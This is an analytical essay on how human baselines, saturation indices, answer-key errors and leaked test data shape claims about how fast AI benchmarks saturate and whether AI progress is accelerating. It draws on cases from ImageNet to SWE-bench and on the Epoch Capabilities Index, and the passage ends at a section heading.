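The human baseline for ImageNet, a 5.1% error rate, comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how two trained annotators labelled photographs from the contest's test set. For each photograph they picked five of 1,000 categories, and the answer counted as correct if the official label was among the five. The first annotator practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more, and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100, labelled 258 more, and got 12.0% wrong. In nearly half of those errors, the annotator had overlooked the right category in the list.

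The best contest entries had error rates of 16.4% in 2012, 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported 4.94%. AI therefore reached human level four years after ImageNet's release if we use the second annotator (2013), and six years after if we use the first (2015). The later date is uncertain because the system beat the first annotator by only 0.16 points, and that annotator's error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 images has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

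A stricter baseline counts an image as a human error only if both annotators got it wrong. On the 204 images that both labelled, this gives a human error rate of 2.4%, while the best system of 2014 got 4.9% wrong. But more than a third of the first annotator's errors came from confusing similar things, such as the more than 120 kinds of dog in ImageNet. Few people would call that a failure of human vision, and *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns that its result doesn't show machines to be better than people at recognising objects in general.

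Researchers long assumed that people get about 4% of words wrong when transcribing Switchboard. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) still used this figure when IBM's system had an error rate of 8.0%. But Stolcke and Droppo (2017) point out in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that the source for the 4% figure cites only a "personal communication".

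*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes how Microsoft remeasured human error. The company added the test recordings to the weekly batch it sent to a commercial transcription firm. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result, and neither knew about the experiment. They got 5.9% of words wrong. Microsoft's system got 5.8% wrong, and the researchers declared human parity in October 2016.

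IBM's researchers thought the 5.9% error rate of Microsoft's transcribers was rather high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), three selected transcribers worked on the same recordings, and a fourth person checked their work. This time the transcription firm knew about the experiment, and each transcriber listened to the audio several times. After checking, their error rates were 5.6%, 5.1% and 5.2%, and IBM took the lowest as the human level. IBM's system, at 5.5%, was better than Microsoft's human level but worse than IBM's. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reports that Microsoft's system reached 5.1% in August 2017.

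Using the old figure of a 4% error rate as human level would have put the date much later. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, reported a record of 4.3% in May 2021, so systems still hadn't reached 4% by then.

More measurement won't settle which figure is right, because human error depends on effort. Stolcke and Droppo cite an earlier study of similar recordings in which transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when they worked very carefully and on 9.6% when they worked quickly. Stolcke and Droppo expected that more transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would do better still, and asked where to set the human standard.

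### Crowd workers on language tests

SQuAD's makers collected at least three crowd workers' answers to each question, then treated one as the human attempt and the others as the answer key. They scored answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with the key's. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives a human score of 86.8. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* uses 91.2 for the same test. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a competing benchmark, uses a different method and puts human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7.

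The best published system on SQuAD scored 77.8 in November 2016, and systems passed 91.2 in September 2018. A straight line between those two points crosses 80.7 in spring 2017 and 86.8 in early 2018. Systems could therefore have taken about 10, 20 or 27 months to reach human level, depending on whether it is set at 80.7, 86.8 or 91.2.

GLUE and SuperGLUE also relied mainly on crowd workers for their human scores. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs how researchers obtained the SuperGLUE scores. Six of the ten tasks used the same procedure, with a sample of 100 questions each. On one of these, people answered 3% of the questions that the systems had to answer. The other four tasks each had their own procedure. For one of them, a task also in GLUE on whether one sentence follows from another, workers practised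 on 20 examples and had to get at least 65% right to continue. Five of them then answered each of 500 questions, and the majority answer counted.

Small samples of human answers can move the date by more than a year. People answered only some of the questions on five of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE's overall score, so the human average of 89.8 has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Google's T5 scored 88.9 five months after the benchmark came out. That is about one and a half standard errors below the human average, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. If people's true average was 88.9 or lower, models reached human level in five months instead of 20.

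### Specialists on knowledge tests

The choice of human baseline moves the date most for MMLU. Crowd workers scored only 34.5%, which systems had already passed when the benchmark was released in September 2020. GPT-2, from the year before, fell just short of that with 32.4%, according to Lee. No system passed the estimated expert score of 89.8% until December 2023, 39 months after the release.

The human scores for MATH, a set of competition problems, come from individuals. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has collected published baselines, lists 40% for a computer science PhD student and 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Almost any date between when models first scored 40% and when they first scored 90% could therefore count as the date they reached human level.

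On GPQA's Diamond questions, people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant subject scored 81.2%, and those from other subjects scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Both figures partly reflect the selection of questions that specialists tended to get right and others tended to get wrong. OpenAI later recruited its own PhD-level experts, who scored 69.7%, and o1 beat this baseline in September 2024. In Epoch AI's runs, o1 was still below 81.2% that December, and Grok 4 was above it in July 2025.

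Specialists are scarce and expensive, so samples tend to be small. Lee reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long tasks take people. A single attempt at a 160-hour task would therefore cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI brought together 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and specialists, who worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. The human score of 35% counts every problem that at least one team solved.

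### Dates under rival baselines

| Benchmark | Easier baseline | First reached | Harder baseline | First reached | Time to human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 12.0% errors | 2013 | 5.1% errors | February 2015 | 4 or 6 years |
| Switchboard | 5.9% errors | October 2016 | 5.1% errors | August 2017 | 24 or 25 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 80.7 F1 | about spring 2017 | 91.2 F1 | September 2018 | about 10 or 27 months |
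| MMLU | 34.5% | before release | 89.8% | December 2023 | 0 or 39 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.7% | September 2024 | 81.2% | December 2024 to July 2025 | 10 or 13 to 20 months |

Changing the baseline moves the Switchboard date by ten months, which hardly matters next to 24 years, but on the newer tests it can double the time or more. The choice of baseline therefore matters much more when comparing recent benchmarks with one another than when comparing the 1990s with today.

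### Comparisons that were unfair to people

When Declerck and colleagues wrote, specialised language systems had overtaken people on most popular leaderboards, and the human baseline had slipped to 8th on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE. They concluded that claims of superhuman performance were not adequately grounded, but that the evidence couldn't show people to be better either. Their judgement covers only systems from early 2023 or earlier, so it can't be used to compare today's models with people.

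Many of the human scores were probably too low. Workers on SQuAD 1.1 were advised to complete five questions in two minutes, for $9 an hour. Workers on ReCoRD, a reading task in SuperGLUE, earned $3.60 an hour, and the human score in *ReCoRD* (2018) comes from one extra worker's answer to each question. The systems, by contrast, had trained on thousands of examples, and teams of researchers had worked to improve them. Better pay and more practice might have raised the human scores and delayed the dates when systems passed them, but nobody has repeated the tests to measure by how much.

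Human baselines also differ in how many people they combine. Most SuperGLUE tasks use the majority answer of five workers, which is a much higher standard than one worker's answer. If five people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and make their errors independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. HellaSwag's baseline of 95.6% is also a majority score, while ReCoRD and SQuAD 1.1 use one worker at a time. The chart always shows the best AI system anyone has built, so the fair comparison is arguably with the best people, or a group of them.

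Faulty answer keys can also distort the comparison between people and systems. In one SuperGLUE question, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A person can't guess which wording is marked true, but a system trained on similar questions may learn patterns in the marking. Declerck and colleagues describe an earlier study of GLUE that kept only the questions on which all five people agreed. People's lead over the systems grew by more than three points on average, and on some tasks the systems scored lower than on the full set, which suggests that they had learned such patterns.

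ImageNet shows a similar pattern. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) found that about 12% of the labels in its validation set are incorrect and that a third of the images should have more than one label. With corrected labels, models trained in the usual supervised way gained at most 1.2% in accuracy, while multimodal language models gained 5% to 6%. Human scores might also rise, since the annotators hadn't learned the dataset's labelling habits from over a million images. The human baseline allowed five answers per image, which would make the effect smaller.

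On Switchboard, correcting errors in the official transcripts reversed the comparison between machines and people. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist make the corrections. Most of them restored contractions, because a script had expanded every one, changing "I'm" to "I am", for example. With the new transcripts and some changes to the scoring rules, IBM's record error rate fell from 4.3% to 2.3%. The better of the professional transcription services they hired scored 4.3%. IBM's system, which in 2021 had fallen short of the old human level of 4%, therefore made about half as many errors as the professionals when both were scored against the corrected transcripts. The linguist had seen the professionals' transcripts while making the corrections, but not any machine's, so the comparison if anything favoured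 people.

A faulty answer key can also make a benchmark seem to last longer. Errors in MMLU's key lower models' scores but not the expert score, which was estimated mainly from real exam results. A model that gets no credit on the 6.5% of questions with errors must answer 96% of the others correctly to reach the expert score of 89.8%. If it gets some of the faulty questions right by guessing, it needs about 94%, still well above 89.8%.

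In 2025, Wei and colleagues examined the human baselines in evaluations of more recent AI models and concluded that they were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support robust comparisons. They published a checklist for improving them. Akhtar and colleagues left human scores out of their definition of saturation partly because the scores are measured inconsistently. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. This information is often unavailable for older benchmarks.

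### Do the faults create a trend?

If the faults were random, they would scatter the dates without making benchmarks seem to saturate faster. For the seven charted benchmarks from ImageNet onwards, the fitted time to human level fell by 8% per year of release. The fall is 5% if we use the second ImageNet annotator as the baseline, or 11% if we instead count T5 as having reached human level on SuperGLUE. These are large changes from a single baseline, though they are smaller than the uncertainty already in the fit. When Switchboard and MNIST are included, the fall is about 10% per year, and neither change moves it by more than about one percentage point.

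Low pay and short time limits for the people tested, and answer keys with patterns that models can learn, all make the crossing date too early. These faults are concentrated in the language tests of 2016 to 2019, which also have the steepest lines on Kiela's chart. Part of the difference in steepness between these tests and the older speech and vision tests is therefore probably due to how researchers measured people.

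People often argue that acceleration is harder to see because the human baseline has shifted from ordinary people to specialists. Specialists' scores are harder to reach, so recent benchmarks should take longer to beat. If AI still beats them quickly, the argument goes, it must be improving even faster than the chart suggests.

Baselines did move from ordinary people to specialists in tests of language and knowledge since 2016, but this pattern doesn't hold across the whole chart. The Switchboard baseline came from professional transcribers, and the ImageNet baseline came from annotators who had practised for the test. Crowd workers supplied the baselines for SQuAD, GLUE, SuperGLUE and HellaSwag before researchers turned to top exam candidates, medallists and PhDs. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, again has a baseline for average participants.

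Within that period the effect is large. If ordinary people were the standard for every benchmark, models would have reached human level on MMLU as soon as it was released. The same is probably true of GPQA, since GPT-4 Turbo scored 42% around the time GPQA was released, while even skilled people from other fields scored 21.9%. A chart of the time taken to reach human level would then drop sharply after 2019. Using specialists as the standard for later benchmarks hides this drop, so the argument is right to that extent.

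Researchers began comparing AI with specialists largely because it had caught up with everyone else. On MMLU, crowd workers scored 34.5% and the best system already scored 48.9%, so researchers could hardly have used the crowd workers' score to track future progress. The expert score restored a gap between AI and people. AI takes longer to reach a specialist baseline than an ordinary person's baseline on the same test. But a test with a specialist baseline doesn't necessarily last longer than an older test, because the models also start from a higher level.

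Comparing expert scores only with other expert scores avoids some of this difficulty. Models took 39 months to reach the expert score on MMLU and between 10 and 20 months on GPQA, which came out three years later. This is consistent with AI now reaching expert scores sooner. But it is only one pair of tests, and the expert score on MMLU is so close to the highest attainable score that the last few points took unusually long.

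### People on the same scale as models

Another approach is to estimate when AI reached the level of a given group of people across many tests at once. In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did this by adding groups of people, treated as if they were models, to the scale that Ho and colleagues had built for models and benchmarks. The lab used mainly technical and scientific tests.

| Group | Position on the scale | When the best models passed it |
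|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Specialist in the field | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of specialists | 2.97 | not yet in the data |
| Top performer | 4.53 | not yet in the data |

The strongest model in that dataset was GPT-5, at 2.81, so the last two rows don't account for models released since. Among the first three groups, each step up changes the date of "human level" by roughly a year or more. One reader objected that average people and specialists still have jobs. The lab replied that the dates concern only accuracy on closed-ended test questions, which is also all the saturation charts can show.

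Most groups had only two to four scores each, often from different tests. To rank the groups sensibly, the lab had to remove eight of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, the average person ranked above the specialists, because the method treats success on any test that is hard for AI as a sign of high ability. Average people had mostly taken common-sense and puzzle tests, which are easy for people but were hard for AI, while specialists had mostly taken difficult science tests.

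A follow-up in late summer 2026 tried to solve this by fitting four skills instead of one. It placed the best models above every group of people on scientific knowledge, roughly level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks, and still below specialists on abstract puzzles. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. In four of ten runs, the method placed the groups of people differently, which moved the forecast dates by a few months to several years. The groups were also partly a matter of judgement. MMLU's 89.8% counted as a specialist's score in the first version and as a top high-school student's in the second.

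## What do larger samples of benchmarks show?

Very few benchmarks have a usable human score, so studies of large numbers of benchmarks have to measure saturation another way.

The broadest sample so far is in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, which Simon Ott and colleagues published in 2022. It includes 3,765 benchmarks from Papers with Code, 2,447 in computer vision and 1,318 in language. The researchers studied the shape of score histories for only the 654 benchmarks that had at least five entries over at least a year. Some of these use more than one scoring rule, so they supplied 1,079 histories, which a clustering program sorted into three groups.

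| Shape of the history | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Plateau followed by a jump | 241 | 22% |

The survey uses ImageNet as its example of steady growth. The ImageNet line on Kiela's chart ends in 2015, when a system passed the human baseline, but researchers kept setting new records on the benchmark for years after that.

### Scaling to the best result so far

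Ott and colleagues measure progress from the first reported result to the best one in the data:

progress = (score − first) / (best − first)

Every history therefore ends at 1, however good the best score is. Suppose a benchmark has a human baseline of 90%. The first system scores 40%, a second scores 60% a year later, and a third scores 62% two years after that. On the survey's scale these scores are 0, 0.91 and 1, which shows an early plateau. On Kiela's scale they are −1, −0.6 and −0.56, which shows that systems have closed less than half of the initial gap to the human baseline.

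According to the survey, a plateau on its scale can mean that models have reached the top of the test, that researchers have run out of methods that work, or that researchers have lost interest. The shape of the curve doesn't show which cause is responsible.

The shape can also change when a new result is added. If a fourth system scores 85% on the example benchmark, the earlier results shrink to 0.44 and 0.49, and the history becomes a plateau followed by a jump. The survey used data exported in July 2022, before GPT-4 and the reasoning models, so some of its 378 early plateaus have probably been followed by jumps.

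The three groups don't reflect speed, because the researchers rescaled every history to the same length before comparing the shapes. A plateau reached after three months can therefore look identical to one reached after three years.

Other parts of the survey do use calendar dates. In language, large gains cluster slightly around 2018 and 2019, and many benchmarks had no new records or no results at all from 2019 onwards. The researchers conclude that a significant fraction of benchmarks quickly moved towards stagnation or saturation, and that this was "especially marked in the recent past". Of the findings from large samples, this comes closest to supporting the claim that benchmarks saturate ever faster.

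This is fairly weak support, though. The number of new language benchmarks created each year rose sharply between 2015 and 2018, so there were more that could stop getting new results a few years later. The survey also counts a benchmark as disbanded if no further results appear before the data end. This would include a benchmark that was between two results in 2021, and the survey's researchers say the cut-off probably inflated the figure for that year.

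Missing results also make benchmarks look inactive. To estimate how many records Papers with Code had missed, the researchers randomly sampled 365 papers that cited any of 20 benchmark datasets. Fourteen reported a new record. At that rate, about 291 of all 7,595 papers citing the datasets would have reported records. Papers with Code had 95 such papers, about a third. Because the estimate rests on 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 54%. Saturation dates based on this source will therefore often be wrong.

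### Ties at the top

Akhtar and colleagues studied far fewer benchmarks but looked at each more closely. They began with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 model reports from major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added benchmarks of underrepresented kinds, such as multilingual ones, for a total of 60.

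The 60 benchmarks include eight of the 12 on Kiela's updated chart, leaving out the three perception tests and SQuAD 1.1. The sample is five times as large as the chart's, but it also consists of famous tests, and the researchers acknowledge that it may overrepresent widely adopted ones.

Their saturation index compares the first and fifth models on a leaderboard. If these score s₁ and s₅ on n questions, then:

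R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two models are exactly tied and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. The researchers call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

The unusual part is the √n. The ordinary standard error of a difference divides by n, the number of questions. But the benchmarks in the sample range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full number the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated. The researchers therefore treat a test of 400 questions as if it had 20. This makes a large difference when the first model scores 90% and the fifth 85%:

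| Sample size in the formula | Standard error | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the square root of 400) | 10.4 points | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 2.14 | 0.01 |

This benchmark is highly saturated with the reduced sample size but hardly saturated with the full one. A gap of 2.14 standard errors is just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The index can therefore give a high saturation rating to a test that still separates the first-ranked model from the fifth.

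Using all the questions wouldn't solve the problem, because it would make the index too strict. On MATH-500, the top five models in the study scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the published index is 0.92. With all 500 questions in the formula, the index would be 0.14, a low rating, even though the gap between the highest and lowest of those scores is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

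The researchers tested how much such choices matter. When they used the full number of questions, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks changed little (the correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. When they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 48% stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any count of saturated benchmarks.

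Under the published settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high category. Humanity's Last Exam is at the low end of the saturation index, at 0.22, with 11.4 points between first and fifth place.

### Tied models that still have room to improve

Akhtar and colleagues also require the tied models to be close to the benchmark's ceiling, but they rarely know the ceiling, so they use the best score achieved so far. The leading model is therefore always at the ceiling, and the formula measures only the tie. If five models all scored 2% on a test, its index would be 1.

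LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, is a similar case. Its index is 0.99, although the top models scored only about 79%. The researchers say the models have stagnated, not completed the task. In slides on the study, Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI-1 as an example of stagnation that ended with a breakthrough.

The top score on a benchmark can still rise considerably after the leading models are tied and the index is high, as happened with GPQA Diamond. In the study's data, the top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, which gives an index of 0.88 on 198 questions. (The data list 564 questions for this set, which would give 0.80.) Both values are in the high category. By September 2026, the top model on the Vals AI leaderboard had reached 95.45%, nearly 8 points above the best score in the study.

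### Old and new benchmarks on the same day

If benchmarks saturate with use, older ones should be saturated more often. Among the benchmarks up to 24 months old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The 11.6-point difference is not statistically significant, because with only 60 benchmarks in total, its standard error is at least 13 points however the benchmarks are divided between the groups.

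The study's abstract nevertheless reports that saturation rises with age. In a regression that considered many properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. The effect of the number of questions is partly built in, since the formula for the index includes that number. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, calls the age result suggestive, not evidence of a law of benchmark ageing.

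Even a firm link between age and saturation wouldn't show acceleration, because a single snapshot doesn't show how many of the older benchmarks were already saturated by the age of two. The older group's 54.5% today is compatible with either 10% or 50% at that age. If it was 10%, the new group's 42.9% would be a large speed-up, but if it was 50%, benchmarks would now be lasting slightly longer.

One way around this is to assume that an unsaturated benchmark has the same chance of saturating every year. In that case, if 42.9% had saturated by the age of two, at least 75% should have saturated by the age of five. The actual share among benchmarks older than five is 54.5%. If the assumption holds, the older benchmarks may have saturated more slowly when they were young.

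But the shortfall could have other explanations. Hard benchmarks outlast easy ones, so the chance of saturating tends to fall with age. Leaderboards for old tests often go without updates, as the researchers themselves complain, and the fifth model on such a list may be old and much weaker, which widens the gap. Tied models can also later separate in score, so a benchmark that was saturated on this definition three years ago may not be now. With groups this small, chance could also explain much of the shortfall.

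### Newer and larger snapshots

The largest recent dataset has the same limitation. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 416 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. It excluded benchmarks with results from fewer than three models and, after further checks, kept 158.

Zhu and colleagues score each benchmark on how well it separates models, how much room it leaves for improvement, and how widely it is used to test capable models. The measure of remaining room is roughly one minus the average score, with stronger models counting for more. Humanity's Last Exam gets 0.63, ARC-AGI-2 gets 0.44, MMLU gets 0.12 and HellaSwag gets 0.08.

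These figures match what most people in the field would expect, but the measure of separation is less reliable. One component is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the best and worst scores. HumanEval gets the maximum 1.00 on this component, although the researchers list it among the tests known to be saturated. Only four models in the dataset reported a HumanEval score, so there were only six pairs to compare. The threshold also shrinks with the range of scores, so even models with close scores can count as different.

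The index accounts for time only through a straight line that the researchers fit to each benchmark's scores over time. They call the line's slope the "conquest rate". Slopes for benchmarks of different ages would be a useful start for studying speed, but the index uses them only to project average scores 30 days ahead. The slopes also depend on which models are released. When weaker models come out, a slope can turn negative even though the benchmark has not become harder, and the researchers then use current scores instead.

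*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* covers 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used. Models had passed 80% on 27 of them (52%). That share is close to the 48% that Akhtar and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. For example, LiveBench, with a best score of about 79%, would count as unsolved under the 80% rule but is among the most saturated tests under the index.

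Most of the benchmarks solved under the 80% rule test common sense, mathematics, general knowledge or reading, while programming and the use of software tools remained comparatively difficult. The only two unsolved benchmarks from before 2023, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, both use video. The benchmarks in a larger sample can therefore have a different average lifespan because they cover a different mix of subjects, just as the early perception tests affect Kiela's chart.

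Better data may come from groups that run the tests themselves. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had added nine benchmarks to its collection in June and then another 13. If it keeps testing new models on old benchmarks, researchers will eventually be able to compare benchmarks at the same age without relying on the scores developers choose to publish.

### Leaked answers and training towards the test

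Akhtar and colleagues think benchmarks saturate mainly because of accumulated exposure. One form is leakage, in which a test's questions and answers end up in a model's training data. Another is training towards the test, in which developers adjust models, prompts and training data to suit a familiar kind of question, perhaps without seeing the actual ones. Both raise benchmark scores more than they raise the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

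There is good evidence that models are exposed to benchmark data. The study cites Balloccu and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark examples. It also cites Deng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 and Claude could fill in missing parts of real test questions more accurately than guessing would allow.

There is much less evidence that exposure causes the pattern in the 60 benchmarks. Age is a poor measure of exposure, because older benchmarks have also been used to test more generations of better models. Citations and use in developers' reports are more direct measures, since a popular test gets more attention and more copies of it circulate online. Yet these measures lost their predictive value once the researchers took age into account. The researchers conclude that accumulated exposure matters and popularity in itself does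 not, but the result could equally mean that exposure matters less than they think.

The study found no systematic difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although keeping test questions private ought to prevent leakage. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Since 48% of all the benchmarks were saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 7% of the time. No result from four benchmarks could therefore have shown convincingly that privacy helps, so the study's slides go too far in titling this point "Myth Busting".

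To estimate how much sooner leaked answers could make a benchmark saturate, suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and answers the rest without leaked answers. The curve that Ho and colleagues use, with a slope of 0.157 and progress of 14 index points a year, converts the extra score into months of progress.

| Honest score | Memorised share | Reported score | Equivalent progress |
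|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 28% | 7 months |
| 70% | 20% | 76% | 2 months |
| 70% | 50% | 85% | 5 months |

Leaked answers inflate low scores the most, because a model that already answers most questions correctly gains little from memorising them. When models are already close to human level on a benchmark, even a leak of half the answers makes them reach it only about five months sooner. That can't explain a fall in the time to human level from 20 years to two, but it matters a lot when the total is ten months. Training towards the test could have a larger effect, since it can help on every question of a given type.

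Exposure could make benchmarks saturate ever faster only if it had also increased over time. Leakage probably has increased, because language models now train on a large part of the public internet, unlike the systems of the 2010s. Open training on a benchmark's own examples helped systems beat SQuAD and GLUE, but later models usually do without it, so training towards the test may have decreased. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect.

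### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of leakage in a leading benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Each comes from a public software project where a person has already fixed the fault, and a model passes if its own fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in August 2024 by having software engineers review problems from an earlier benchmark and remove the faulty ones, but stopped reporting scores on it eighteen months later.

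OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, the company audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

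The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The record was already 80.9%. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, its page about its own runs of the benchmark, although it had previously estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with, so some of the others may also be faulty.

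But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had been added to the software around version 4.1, which it could have learned from the published release notes.

The company then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so after receiving little more than a problem's ID number.

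Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months. Leaks don't necessarily explain the whole rise, since earlier models may also have used leaked solutions to some of these problems. But the scores had become hard to interpret, because faulty tests lowered them while leaks raised them. If 6 points of a model's 80.9% came from remembered solutions, it had solved only about 75% of the set without them, and the benchmark would have had more left to measure than its scores suggested.

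OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with longer and more realistic tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI had audited this benchmark too, found almost 30% of it to be broken, and withdrawn its recommendation less than half a year after making it.

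A rise of 57 points in eight months suggests very fast saturation, and much of it is surely real progress in programming. But if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken ones scores only 70%. To reach 80.3%, it must also pass at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original solution, or some of the tests may have been too lenient.

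## Is AI progress itself speeding up?

A capability index combines many benchmarks, so leaked answers, faulty tests and small starting gaps affect it less than they affect any single benchmark. If AI is improving faster, the best score on the index should be rising faster too.

The Epoch Capabilities Index can compare models that never took the same test if other models link the tests. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and scored 50%, while a new model took only a hard test and also scored 50%. A third model took both, scoring 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.157 per index point, the S-shaped curve puts the third model 14 points above the old one and the new model 14 points above the third, so the new model is 28 points above the old one. The real calculation uses all such overlaps and estimates each test's slope at the same time.

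Epoch AI's index currently combines 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, each with at least four benchmark results. Epoch first adjusts the raw benchmark scores so that random guessing counts as zero and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, the highest attainable score counts as 100%. The second adjustment can be large, since 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's main set had errors. The index leaves out models released before 2023 because too few results exist for them. Its zero point is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between index scores are meaningful.

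### Before and after 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. Based on how far the models scatter around the lines, the 90% ranges are roughly 4 to 9 points and 13 to 15 points, so the speed-up is somewhere between 1.6-fold and 3-fold.

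The earlier pace is the less certain of the two because it depends heavily on GPT-4. That model scored 126.2, and almost a year later the record was only 126.5. Over the following 12 months, models without reasoning gained 11 points. The slow average therefore mostly reflects the year after GPT-4, when the record barely rose, and progress may have sped up before reasoning models arrived. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI supports this. It found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, starting in April 2024. The analysis extended the data back to December 2021, but Epoch AI warned that the oldest scores are very uncertain.

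Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible curves by how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined score for mathematics. Two separate straight lines fitted best, with the later line two to three times as steep as the earlier one. But several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so it is unclear whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

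The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress may not have sped up because developers haven't focused their training on these conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would have been hard to detect.

Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. The trend line for reasoning models predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174, so the new score is at the top of the range expected at the old pace. Epoch AI noted that it is "just one data point". The record rose from 155 in December 2025 to 174 eleven months later, or about 21 points a year. That is well above the old pace of 14, but each score could be off by a few points, and a period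 that ends on a surprising record tends to look steep. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, so a real change this autumn should become visible fairly soon.

Separate evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR found that progress on the company's own version of the index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, but was uncertain why, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's broader estimate as progress at about twice the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October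 2026* (2026) discloses.

### Longer and longer tasks

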